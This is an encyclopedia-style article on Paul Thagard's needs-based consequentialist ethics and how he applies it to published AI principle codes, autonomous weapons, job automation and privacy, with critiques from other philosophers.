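# Paul Thagard's needs-based proposals for the ethics of artificial intelligence

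## Thagard's ethics of vital needs

Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, judges actions and policies by how well they satisfy vital human needs, and has applied this test to artificial intelligence (AI). He was a professor of philosophy at the University of Waterloo, Ontario, from 1992 to 2016, according to his curriculum vitae (Thagard, 2025). In *AI Boom or Doom?*, the draft of a book due in February 2027, he says he has spent more than forty years building computer models that approximate human intelligence (Thagard, 2026). He presented his ethical theory in *The Brain and the Meaning of Life* (2010) and developed accounts of morality and justice in *Natural Philosophy* (2019). In *Bots and Beasts* (2021), which compares intelligence in machines, animals and people, he used his ethical theory to recommend policies for AI.

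Thagard calls his theory needs-based consequentialism. Consequentialists hold that the results of an act make it right or wrong, but they disagree about which results matter. Thagard judges an act by how far it satisfies or frustrates the vital needs of everyone it affects.

### What makes a need vital

People use the word "need" for many things that have no moral weight. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Ferrari owner who can truthfully say that the car needs new leather seats, but nobody has a duty to supply them. A vital need, in Thagard's sense, is something that people must have to live and function well as human beings. It does not depend on what they want, so a patient may need a drug that she has never heard of. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished such needs by asking whether a person could escape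 the requirement by giving up a desire. Someone who needs a ticket because she wants to see a match can give up that wish, but a sick person will be harmed without medicine whatever she wants.

Biological needs such as food require little argument. For psychological needs, Thagard relies on self-determination theory, in which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan identify three basic needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. In *Neurology, psychology, and the meaning of life*, a critical essay on the 2010 book, Landau (2012) quotes Thagard's definitions of these needs. Competence is effectiveness that comes from taking on challenges and mastering one's physical and social surroundings. A person has autonomy when her activities feel "self-chosen and self-endorsed". Relatedness is a sense of closeness to other people, with the security and belonging that go with it.

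Thagard has to show that people need these things and do not merely enjoy them. He cites findings that all three correlate with well-being, and that circumstances that block them correlate with poorer motivation and performance. Widowhood, divorce and unemployment all lower life satisfaction. He also cites evidence from neuroscience that people in love show more activity in brain regions that use dopamine, and that in one experiment a dose of the hormone oxytocin raised trust between players of a financial game by 17 per cent.

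Nearly all the support for the three needs comes from the psychological findings. As Landau points out, the claim that people need relatedness would be no weaker if love activated a different part of the brain. Thagard answers in the book that a neural basis shows these needs to be biological as well as psychological. But a craving for cigarettes also has a neural basis, so brain scans cannot distinguish needs from wants.

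Other theorists of need have produced longer lists using different methods. David Braybrooke asked what a person must have to act as citizen, parent, householder and worker, and his list includes companionship, education, recreation and freedom from harassment. Len Doyal and Ian Gough started from two basic needs, physical health and the mental capacity to deliberate and choose, and derived a dozen narrower ones. Close relationships appear on both lists. Both also include education, but neither includes competence in Thagard's sense, so competence is probably the most contestable of his three.

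Distinguishing a need from the things that satisfy it makes the lists look less parochial. Everyone needs protection from disease, but sensible precautions in the Arctic differ from those in places where mosquitoes carry malaria. David Miller similarly treats food as a need in any society and literacy as a need in technologically advanced ones. The distinction comes from the wider literature on needs, and Thagard's theory can easily use it.

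### Deciding when needs conflict

Needs often conflict, both within one person's life and between people. Thagard's account of how to choose between them comes from his work on reasoning. In *The Brain and the Meaning of Life*, an essay summarising his book of the same title, Thagard (2012) describes a decision as "inference to the best plan", in which a person selects the actions that best accomplish a set of goals and may revise those goals along the way. People make moral decisions the same way, taking into account the consequences for everyone involved.

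Behind the phrase lies a formal model of coherence that Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt published in 1998. The model starts with a set of elements, here goals and possible actions, and the task is to accept some and reject the rest. Two elements that fit together have a positive constraint between them, which holds if both are accepted or both rejected. Two that conflict have a negative constraint, which holds if exactly one is accepted. Each constraint *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the best division of the elements is the one that maximises

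W = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*, summed over the constraints that hold.

Suppose a care home must decide during an epidemic whether to stop family visits. Stopping them serves the residents' need for health (weight 5), and allowing them serves their need for relatedness (weight 3). The home cannot do both (weight 10), and each need should be accepted in its own right because it is vital (weight 6 each). The weights add up to 30. If the home stops visits but still accepts both needs as goals, only the link between visits and relatedness fails, so the score is 27. Allowing visits scores 25, and no other combination scores more than 25. Relatedness remains an accepted goal even though the plan does not meet it, which gives the home a reason to look for another way to meet it, such as meetings through a window.

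The numbers in this example are invented, which points to the main difficulty. The reviewer of the 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Thagard gives no criteria for choosing the best plan, since goals and actions can cohere in more than one way. Thagard holds that emotions in human brains mark some goals as more valuable than others, which explains how people come to weight their goals but not which weights they should use.

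Thagard replies in the book that moral principles are hard to settle because our knowledge is limited, given the "huge complexity" of working out how much each psychological need matters and what each available action would bring about. On this view, better psychology should narrow moral disagreement. The reviewer is not convinced, and the doubt seems fair for comparisons between different needs, since no common unit relates a shortfall of food to a shortfall of company. Within a single need, measurement is often possible. For example, someone who requires 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a shortfall of 500, which can be compared with a neighbour's.

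David Wiggins, an influential philosopher of need, offers questions for ranking needs that Thagard does not. He asks how bad the harm would be if a need went unmet, how urgent it is to prevent that harm, how fixed the need is, and whether anything could substitute for the thing needed. In the care home, a telephone call can replace some of what a visit provides, but nothing can replace survival. These questions make it possible to rank many cases, though not all, without a common unit. Thagard also has a standard of justice that limits the problem. Oxford University Press's table of contents for *Natural Philosophy* lists a section headed "Needs Sufficiency" in the chapter on justice. A standard of sufficiency requires that everyone have enough, not that the total be as large as possible. When there is not enough for everyone, it is still necessary to decide which needs take priority.

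### Pleasure, duty and rights

Classical utilitarians judge actions by their consequences for pleasure and pain, and many later utilitarians judge them by the satisfaction of preferences. Thagard disagrees with the classical view because he holds that a happy life can still lack meaning, as in the case of a happy drug addict whose drug has no unpleasant long-term effects. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Thagard's use of neuroscience makes this position harder to defend, because the brain's reward system responds to inessential desires as well as to needs. An argument based on reward would therefore favour whatever stimulates that system most. To avoid that result, Thagard has to base his argument on what people cannot do without.

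James Griffin's example of a group of scholars shows how needs and preferences can conflict. The scholars can have either a library extension or exercise equipment for their health, and they prefer the extension. Health is a need and the extension only a well-informed wish, yet it seems odd to insist on the equipment. A preference utilitarian can simply favor the extension. A needs theorist can answer that the scholars should take part in the decision, as Braybrooke and Doyal and Gough recommend for policy on needs generally. Thagard's theory contains a further reason not to insist, although he does not give it in reply to Griffin. Autonomy is itself a vital need, so anyone applying the theory must weigh the loss of autonomy in overruling the scholars.

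Thagard's ethics differs from duty-based ethics partly in method. Immanuel Kant sought moral principles through reason alone. Thagard rejects that approach, along with appeals to religious teaching and to intuitions that are supposedly beyond doubt. But an ethics based on needs could still be duty-based rather than consequentialist. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Philosophy of Need*, the philosopher Sarah Clark Miller draws on Kant to argue for a duty to meet other people's vital needs. The reviewer of Thagard's book likewise thinks that one could build a duty-based theory on his list of needs. The duty-based and consequentialist versions would disagree about cases where frustrating one person's needs would serve the needs of several others.

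Thagard tries to close that gap by appealing to rights. In the 2012 essay he judges acts by their consequences "subject to constraints" that come from human biology and social needs, and he says that evidence about vital needs can support conclusions about human rights. A right not to be tortured would then rest on what torture does to people. He leaves open in the essay whether enough other needs could ever override such a right.

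For practical questions, Thagard also uses four values familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting people's choices), and justice (fairness). He later sorts published AI principles by these values. In his theory, doing good means satisfying vital needs, harming means frustrating them, and a just society is one in which everyone's needs are sufficiently met. Autonomy fits less neatly, because the value concerns how others treat a person's choices, while the psychological need is to feel that those choices are one's own. A person who has been skillfully manipulated may still feel this way, even though the manipulator didn't respect their choices.

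### Animals and machines

A theory about the needs of all affected requires an account of who can have needs. In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard (2021) approaches this question by comparing mental abilities, using "report cards" to grade smart computers and animals on features of human intelligence. He concludes that consciousness began when animals such as fish developed brains large enough to combine thoughts, and that AI still falls short of human capacities for consciousness, emotion and creativity. In the preface, he writes that these conclusions have important implications for the moral treatment of animals and intelligent computers, and names vital needs as the basis of his ethics.

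Together, these commitments imply that animals count morally in their own right. A fish or a dog has biological needs, and if it is conscious it can suffer when they go unmet. Thagard defines people's vital needs as what they must have to live as human beings, so a dog's vital needs would be what it must have to live as a dog. An animal need not share every human need, and a solitary species may not need relatedness.

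Whether a computer has needs depends on what "need" means. Colton's *To Have a Need* (2023) distinguishes a goal need, for something that promotes an aim, from a welfare need, for something that helps a life reach a certain minimum quality. Colton also observes that when we say an employee "needs firing", the need is not the employee's. Similarly, a data centre needs electricity for the purposes of its owners and users. If nothing can go well or badly for the machine itself, it has no welfare need, and on a needs-based view nobody can wrong it by switching it off. The 2021 verdict on consciousness and emotion therefore supports giving moral weight to animals but not to the computers of the time.

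Thagard has since withdrawn the part of that assessment that concerns AI's abilities. He had expected the gaps in its performance to take centuries to fill, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 he decided that he had "never been so wrong so fast". In the 2026 draft he still writes of a rising possibility of "moral agents that are machines without human needs", which could reason about right and wrong but would have no needs of their own to weigh. He also allows that an AI model with consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning could claim the same freedom to act as humans have, and perhaps a vote. Voting would raise a problem because a model can copy itself into any number of voters. Thagard places these possibilities in the remote future. If they arrived, he would have to explain which of the machine's needs such a right protected, because he grounds the rights of humans in their needs.

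### From facts about needs to obligations

Thagard agrees with David Hume that one cannot simply derive claims about how things ought to be from claims about how they are. Landau asks how findings from psychology can then establish what is valuable. Thagard argues that relatedness, competence and autonomy matter because people require them to function as human beings. This argument needs the further premise that functioning in this way is worthwhile, and Landau contends that Thagard assumes it. Landau also doubts the premise itself. A human rights activist in solitary confinement in the Soviet Union lacked company, autonomy and any scope for mastery, yet many would still call her life meaningful. An ascetic might find that other people get in the way.

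Thagard replied to Landau in a short 2013 article, arguing that Landau had looked for foundations where the book relied on coherence, in which beliefs about facts and values support one another and none has to be the foundation for the rest. Landau responded in *Coherentism, brain science, and the meaning of life* that this change of method does not help, because Thagard has not shown his position to be more coherent than that of the nihilist, who denies that life has any meaning. Landau had already argued that if most people turned out to be bad most of the time, that finding would cohere best with the goal of making people bad. This argument works only against a coherentism that considers facts alone. A coherentist may also consider existing moral convictions, nearly all of which would conflict with that goal.

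The objection has less force in ethics than in the debate about the meaning of life. Landau grants that many discussions of value can assume that human life is worth living, and people who argue about weapons or employment seldom deny it. The activist's case also looks different in ethics. Even if her life had meaning, her jailers wronged her, largely because they frustrated her needs.

Brian Barry raised a different doubt in 1965. He argued that saying someone needs a thing always means that she needs it *for* some further end, and that the only interesting moral questions concern that end. If people need food to avoid harm, then avoiding harm is what matters morally, and the word "need" adds nothing. Wiggins replied that some needs have their purpose fixed by the meaning of the word. Someone who says that a baby needs its nappy changed has not left out a goal because, for Wiggins, avoiding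 harm is part of what such a need is.

Colton agrees that needs are linked to harm but rejects Wiggins's account of the link. On that account, a person needs something if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. Someone stranded in the desert at nightfall in shorts and a T-shirt could be saved by a fire, warm clothes or a vehicle. None of these appears in every future in which she survives, so the account implies that she needs none of them in particular. Colton instead proposes that, roughly, a person needs something if her life would go worse without it than with it, in a way that bears on whether her life reaches a satisfactory level.

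This repair concedes part of Barry's point, since the quality of a life now explains why needs matter. Thagard can accept this. He already treats needs as requirements for living as a human being, and a consequentialist loses little by admitting that unmet needs are bad because of what they do to people. His view remains distinctive for its claim that research can identify in advance which deprivations do the most damage. Colton's analysis also covers danger. If a bomb has a 70 per cent chance of going off, a person nearby needs to get away from it, even though she may turn out to be unharmed if she stays. A needs-based ethics that adopts this point can condemn a policy for exposing people to a serious risk, even if no one has yet been injured.

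## How Thagard sorts and judges published AI principles

Thagard writes in the 2026 draft that few people paid much attention to the morality of AI until the 2010s. Governments, professional bodies, groups of researchers and companies such as IBM then began to publish principles for developing it. Most of these codes are lists of short statements, for example that AI should be safe or fair. In the last chapter of *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard sorts one of the best-known codes, the Asilomar principles, under the four values of beneficence, nonmaleficence, autonomy and justice. He does the same for eight more codes in an online supplement.

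### Nine codes and four values

The Asilomar principles came out of a conference in California in January 2017. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI and tried to distil it into principles. They kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the attendees supported. A California resolution, available on LegiScan, quotes them in full. Principle 1, that research should aim at "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", plainly belongs under beneficence. Principle 2, on research funding, is harder to place because it concerns harm, benefit and justice. It includes questions about protecting systems from hackers, maintaining people's "resources and purpose" as automation spreads, and making legal systems fairer.

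In *Supplement to Bots and Beasts, ch. 8*, Thagard deals with such cases by letting a principle fall under more than one value. The table shows how many principles he places under each value. IEEE is a professional body for engineers, and a group of British researchers wrote the robotics principles.

| Code | Principles | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Autonomy | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
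| European Commission (draft) | 15 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Google | 11 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| IBM | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IEEE | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Institute for Ethical AI | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Montreal Declaration | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotics principles | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 35 | 42 | 14 | 15 |

Thagard gives the total for beneficence as 36, but the principles he lists add up to 35. His other totals are correct. He concludes that most of the 68 principles, like the Asilomar principles, concern benefits and harms, and that fewer concern autonomy and justice.

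In 2018, for example, Google published seven principles and a list of four kinds of application it would not pursue, which Thagard "elevated into principles" to make eleven. He places social benefit and scientific excellence under beneficence, avoiding unfair bias under justice, and safety testing under nonmaleficence. Privacy and accountability to people each fall under every value except justice. Google's promise to make its technology available for uses that fit the other principles falls under all four values. If he numbered the four bans in Google's order, he places those on harmful technologies, weapons and surveillance under nonmaleficence alone, and the ban on uses contrary to international law and human rights under justice alone.

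Some of these choices are debatable, even by Thagard's own standards. He counts Google's privacy principle under autonomy but not its ban on surveillance. Yet in *Policy Recommendations*, an extract from the same chapter of *Bots and Beasts*, he says that privacy violations can reduce freedom, and he objects to killer robots on grounds of autonomy as well as harm. By the same reasoning, the bans on surveillance and weapons arguably belong under autonomy too, which would raise the total for autonomy from 14 to 16.

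### What the totals can support

Thagard's conclusion is sound as a description of these eight codes. Of their 68 principles, 58 fall under beneficence, nonmaleficence or both, and only 25 under autonomy, justice or both. The imbalance remains when each code has equal weight, so the European Commission's long list does not cause it. On that basis, an average of 48 per cent of a code's principles fall under beneficence and 62 per cent under nonmaleficence, compared with 21 per cent under autonomy and 19 per cent under justice.

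The gap nearly disappears, however, if one counts codes instead of principles. All eight codes include at least one principle that Thagard places under autonomy, and all but the robotics principles include one that he places under justice. Fewer lines on a value need not mean that drafters care less about it, since they may need only one line to require fairness but give safety, security and misuse a line each.

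A larger survey, *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019) by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, grouped the contents of 84 sets of guidelines into 11 clusters and counted how many documents included each one. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, nonmaleficence in 60, beneficence in 41, and freedom and autonomy in 34. Autonomy ranks low here too, but justice ranks well above beneficence. Part of the difference from Thagard's results arises because Jobin and her colleagues had separate clusters for transparency, responsibility and privacy, whereas Thagard had to fit everything into four columns. Almost anything that makes a system work better or more safely can count as a benefit or as the avoidance of a harm, so those two columns get the most entries.

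A tally also doesn't show how strict a principle is. The robotics principles rule out robots designed mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Google's ban on weapons had no such exception, but both count once under nonmaleficence.

The totals also depend on Thagard's judgement alone. A second person sorting the principles independently would show how much this matters, though the gap is so wide that the broad pattern would probably hold. The choice of codes is a more serious limitation. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the principles of the past decade, including Asilomar's, as largely driven by industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns of "ethics washing", in which businesses and public bodies talk about ethics to protect their image and carry on as before. Organisations with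 that motive would favour a general promise to do good over a ban on a profitable product, because the promise costs them less.

### What needs add to a list

A list of principles does not explain why each item is on it. Jobin and her colleagues found that guidelines differed on why principles mattered, even when they shared the same ones. On Thagard's theory, a principle belongs on the list if following it helps to satisfy vital needs. He sums up his policy advice in the slogan "need not greed".

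Thagard's theory of vital needs helps to distinguish ends from means. In this theory, people have no vital need for scientific excellence in AI, so Google's principle on it matters only because careless research can hurt people. Autonomy is itself a vital need, so frustrating it is a harm. Principles that protect autonomy should therefore also fall under beneficence or nonmaleficence, and Thagard's table places 11 of the 14 there. The exceptions are IBM's principle on users' data rights, IEEE's on people's control of their data, and the Montreal Declaration's on respect for autonomy. His theory gives no obvious reason to treat these three differently.

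Thagard's focus on needs also affects whose interests count. The Montreal Declaration calls for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient beings, while most of Google's code deals with people and society. Thagard does not compare the codes on this point, but Montreal's wording fits his theory better because he holds that animals' needs count too.

Luciano Floridi and colleagues compared six sets of principles, including Asilomar's, in *AI4People* (2018). They used the same four values but decided they needed a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how an AI system works and find out who is responsible for it. Thagard has no column for explicability and places IBM's principle on explainability and IEEE's on transparency under nonmaleficence, presumably because hidden errors do damage.

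The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Floridi and his colleagues value explicability largely for how it supports the other four principles. People cannot judge whether a system is harmful or unfair without knowing what it does. But if a bank's software correctly refuses someone a loan, an explanation would not reverse the decision, so avoiding harm, in the ordinary sense, gives the bank little reason to provide one. A needs theorist could reply that people who never learn the reasons for such decisions cannot plan their lives or improve their prospects, which frustrates their needs for autonomy and competence. This is a good reply, but it implies that transparency belongs under autonomy as well.

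Considering needs should also help when principles conflict. For example, a hospital might want to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records without asking them. Beneficence favours the plan, but respect for autonomy counts against it, and the four values are not ranked. Under Thagard's theory, the hospital would consider future patients' need for accurate diagnosis and present patients' need for control over their own affairs. It could then look for a plan that serves both, for instance by asking for consent or by using differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise to results so that they disclose little about any individual. If an advertising company wanted the same records to increase sales, only a want would be weighed against the patients' need.

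The theory therefore distinguishes two cases that a list of principles alone does not. It is less useful if every safeguard makes the hospital's diagnoses worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that machine learning often involves a trade-off between privacy and product quality. Thagard's policy recommendations include no procedure for such cases, and his model of coherence does not specify how much weight each need should have.

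### Rights and other needs-based proposals

Human-rights approaches begin with protections that international law already recognises. A right gives a particular person a claim against a particular government or company, which a list of values or a theory of needs doesn't do by itself. Such claims can be hard to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose privacy a digital company has violated must identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did, and find a court that accepts the case.

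Thagard's table has no separate category for rights. He puts IEEE's principle on human rights under beneficence and justice, but Google's ban on uses that violate human rights under justice alone. A defender of rights could object to both classifications, since many rights, such as freedom of expression, protect people's choices.

Montemayor (2023) combines needs with rights. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, he uses basic human needs to explain human rights and dignity, and wants the existing international framework of rights to govern AI. He also argues that value alignment is several problems, because aligning a system with moral norms differs from aligning it with standards of knowledge or with political norms. Like Thagard, he thinks needs provide an objective basis for ethics. But Thagard weighs needs against one another, whereas Montemayor makes them the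 basis of a dignity that all humans share and that the law should protect. The difference would matter if a surveillance system served the needs of many people by frustrating those of a few. A rights-based approach gives those few a claim against the system however much others benefit, while Thagard would need his constraint about rights to reach the same result.

Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, start from the abilities of machines. They criticise the common assumption that ethicists should find the true moral theory and program it into AI with human-level autonomy. Present and near-future systems are "semi-autonomous", meaning they can choose and act only within limits. Animals, children and people with diminished capacities are also semi-autonomous, and the three compare our obligations in each case. They conclude that AI should follow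 principles and restrictions that protect human interests, but that this approach is acceptable only as long as we do not aim to build machines with human-level autonomy.

Thagard's test is whether a machine has needs, while for Rieder and colleagues the important threshold is autonomy. A machine could presumably become autonomous without having needs. Rieder and colleagues would then have to reconsider the priority of human interests, but Thagard would not. "Interests" is also a broader term than "needs", since people have an interest in many things they can do without.

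In *Needs and artificial intelligence*, Human and Watkins (2023) focus more on design and call for "needs-aware" AI systems, which developers would build to take account of people's needs. This could complement Thagard's approach, because regulators can use needs to judge a finished product and designers can use them to decide what to build. Designers would still have to infer needs from what users say and do, which mostly reveals what they want.

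### How the codes have changed

Some of the codes Thagard counted have since changed. For the European Commission, he used a December 2018 draft that listed beneficence among five ethical principles. The Commission's expert group dropped beneficence from the final version of April 2019, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The final guidelines also contain seven practical requirements, including well-being. Thagard placed 11 of the draft's 15 principles under beneficence, so sorting the final text would probably give a more even result.

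Google made a more drastic change on 4 February 2025, when it removed its whole list of applications that it would not pursue. All four bans had still been in place on 30 January, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Google's 2018 code followed an outcry over Project Maven, a contract to provide AI to the US Department of Defense, and the company then chose not to renew the contract, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). *Google Revises AI Principles, Lifting Ban on Weapons and Surveillance Applications* notes that the pledge on weapons and surveillance set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft.

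When reporters asked about the change, a Google spokesperson pointed to a blog post. The post argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). EPIC, an American privacy group, called the new principles vague.

Removing the four bans from Thagard's table would barely change his totals. Nonmaleficence would fall from 42 to 39 and justice from 15 to 14, and most of the remaining 64 principles would still concern benefits and harms. Yet the bans were the most specific commitments in Google's code. Anyone could have checked whether the company was building weapons, which is much easier than checking whether it is socially beneficial.

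SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that, in place of the bans, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback to keep its systems in line with "user goals", social responsibility and accepted principles of international law and human rights. On Thagard's theory, users' goals are a poor substitute for a ban, because the user of a weapon or surveillance system is the army or agency that operates it, and the people whose needs are most at risk are its targets.

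## Autonomous weapons, employment and privacy

Anyone applying Thagard's theory has to count the needs of the people an army aims a weapon at, including enemy soldiers. They also have to count the needs of workers a firm replaces with software and people a government watches.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles, which navies have used since the 1970s, meet this definition. The present dispute is mostly about weapons that would find and kill people.

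In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard objects to killer robots on grounds of both harm and autonomy. In the 2026 draft, he lists autonomous weapons among the ways AI could reduce freedom, along with disinformation and decisions by "evil leaders in government and business". He also fears that governments will automate war and start a conflict that destroys most of civilisation, for instance because AI models in rival countries miscalculate. To prevent this, he wants international agreements, "perhaps enacted through the United Nations", to limit military uses of AI.

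An agreement to limit military AI, of the kind Thagard describes, would differ from a ban on autonomous weapons. It could cover a model that advises a president on a nuclear launch, which a ban would not cover because a person still gives the order. It could also leave some autonomous weapons legal.

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Its signatories included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, the signatories expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They warned of an arms race in which the weapons, needing no rare materials, would become cheap, reach the black market and end up with terrorists and dictators. Few of these researchers expected machines to turn on their makers.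 Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, which discusses a later pledge that Russell also signed, describes malicious AI as the last thing that most signatories worried about.

The proposed ban has an exception for defence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, would allow antimissile systems that fire automatically at an incoming warhead, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*. Thagard's theory would support that exception, because these systems protect lives and destroy only objects.

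Other philosophers think autonomous weapons could also save lives when used to attack. Vincent Müller has argued that killer robots are probably good news, and Don Howard has defended them as a possible way to reduce deaths. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and an army can let it hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres conclude that armies should replace people only with "ethical" autonomous weapons, but that such weapons should then do the fighting until someone finds a better way to fight ethically. Their proposal depends on a machine that can tell a soldier who is surrendering from one who is still fighting.

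Much of this disagreement is about facts. In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 100 attacks a year and kills four civilians in each, or 400 in all. Autonomous weapons then halve the deaths per attack, as their defenders hope. If the number of attacks stays the same, 200 fewer civilians die each year. But if the weapons are so cheap, and so safe for the side using them, that the army attacks 250 times, it kills 500. Müller could therefore be right that the weapons reduce deaths per attack, even if Russell is right that they increase the total.

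Thagard also fears a wider war, and that risk is much harder to estimate. If the weapons raised the yearly chance of a war that kills ten million people by one in ten thousand, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, five times the number saved in the favourable case. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small. A needs-based case for a ban therefore depends on predictions, and someone who accepted Thagard's ethics but made different predictions could consistently oppose a ban. If autonomy matters as a need, his objection about autonomy also depends on a question of fact, namely how much these weapons would frustrate that need.

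Some critics argue from dignity that a machine cannot respect the humanity of the person it kills, so killing by machine is wrong even if fewer people die. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, finds the foundations of this argument weaker than some of them suppose. Its strongest version works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a commander is using the robot to kill, whether that is disrespectful depends on convention, much as a bow shows respect only where people understand it that way. Sparrow still thinks the version based on convention is enough to justify prohibition.

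One problem with relying on convention, however, is that conventions change, and people who grew used to machines that kill might stop seeing them as an insult. A civilian in a war zone might also prefer the weapon less likely to hit her, regardless of what it expresses. Thagard's theory grounds that preference in her need to survive, so the needs-based argument seems the better guide when the difference in deaths is large and well established, but for autonomous weapons the difference is not yet large or well established.

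Sparrow raised a separate problem in 2007. When an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, someone should stand trial, but it is hard to say who. The designers built it to act without them, the commander could not foresee what it would do, and nobody can punish a machine. Defenders of these weapons reply that societies already accept technologies that sometimes kill, as long as they set a standard of reliability and hold people responsible for meeting it. On a consequentialist view like Thagard's, accountability matters mainly because it makes future crimes less likely. A weapon with an excellent record would therefore weaken Sparrow's objection for Thagard, though not for someone who thinks the victims are owed a trial.

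The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. According to Scientific American, an earlier impasse led campaigners to consider a treaty among willing countries, as happened with land mines and cluster munitions. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The Convention's members had already asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. If the group agrees on the elements, states would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

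Many states in the talks favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the others, which is close to the limits Thagard calls for. Canada, his own country, has been cautious. In *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Martin described Canada's position as deliberately ambiguous and urged the country to support a binding treaty.

### Employment

Thagard is concerned about more than lost wages because, he writes in the 2026 draft, well-being depends partly on meeting a need for competence, which "often comes from achievements and accomplishments connected to working". He mentions companies that have laid off hundreds of customer-service agents and replaced them with chatbots, and software engineers who find ChatGPT useful but worry that it will make their skills obsolete. He thinks managers may be next as AI gets better at analysing data and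 predicting trends.

Thagard argues for regulation that makes AI serve human needs, and he treats employment as one area where governments may have to limit AI. His account of competence gives a way to compare the usual remedies for lost jobs, though he does not choose between them in the draft's opening chapter.

The word "often" matters because people also become good at raising children, playing music or running a football club, and plenty of jobs give them little chance to become good at anything. *Think twice* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' guide to AI for Canadian citizens, includes the erosion of job quality through workplace surveillance among the technology's harms. If software times a warehouse worker's every movement, she may keep her income but lose most of her say over how she works, and a count of jobs would not show this loss.

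For example, a firm that employs 200 customer-service agents at $40,000 a year each could replace 160 of them with a chatbot that costs $2 million a year, saving $4.4 million a year. Many customers would benefit from getting answers at midnight without waiting. A customer with an unusual problem, such as a missing delivery of medicine, may have more trouble reaching someone who can solve it. The owners would receive most of the savings, which on Thagard's theory count for much less if spent on luxuries than if spent on someone's food or medical care.

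The 160 agents lose the income that pays for food and housing. They also lose daily contact with colleagues and the chance to solve problems for other people. If the government replaces their wages in full, their biological needs are as secure as before, but the money doesn't give them a way to use their skills or people to work with. Some will find both elsewhere. Others, especially those who live alone or took pride in the job, may not.

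The firm could also keep its agents and give them AI to work with. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received a tool that suggested replies during conversations. The agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. At that rate the firm in the example would need about 174 agents for the same work, and could probably cut the other 26 posts by not replacing people who leave. It would save about $1 million before paying for the tool, over $3 million less than with the chatbot. Under Thagard's theory this plan is better, unless the extra savings from the chatbot would meet needs as serious as those of the dismissed staff. The theory does not settle who should bear the cost of forgoing those savings, and a firm that forgoes them may go out of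 business if its competitors all use chatbots.

Supporters of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, can accept most of this argument but reject its conclusion. They would let firms automate, tax the gains, and leave people to decide what to do with their time. This is the most serious rival to protecting jobs, because it appeals to autonomy, which is also one of Thagard's needs. Money can help with psychological needs too. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work, and the recipients reported higher life satisfaction and less mental strain than a comparison group. But the trial lasted only two years in a country where most adults had jobs, so it is weak evidence about a society in which few people work.

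The dispute is about how replaceable work is. A basic income could meet all the needs that employment now meets if most people can satisfy their need for competence outside a job. Otherwise, even a generous payment will leave many of them worse off. Thagard's theory treats work as one way to satisfy the need for competence, so it does not settle whether most people can satisfy that need without a job.

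Retraining is aimed directly at the need for competence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Policy Challenges and Recommendations* proposes better retraining programmes and updated social security. But a course helps only if it leads to a job, and a former agent who learns bookkeeping may find that AI is already doing that work. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest suggests passing laws now that would take effect only if job losses mounted, with measures such as extra unemployment benefits, higher taxes on the rich or a universal wage. Legislators would then not need to agree on a forecast. But laws triggered by unemployment would not take effect when people moved from skilled jobs into worse ones.

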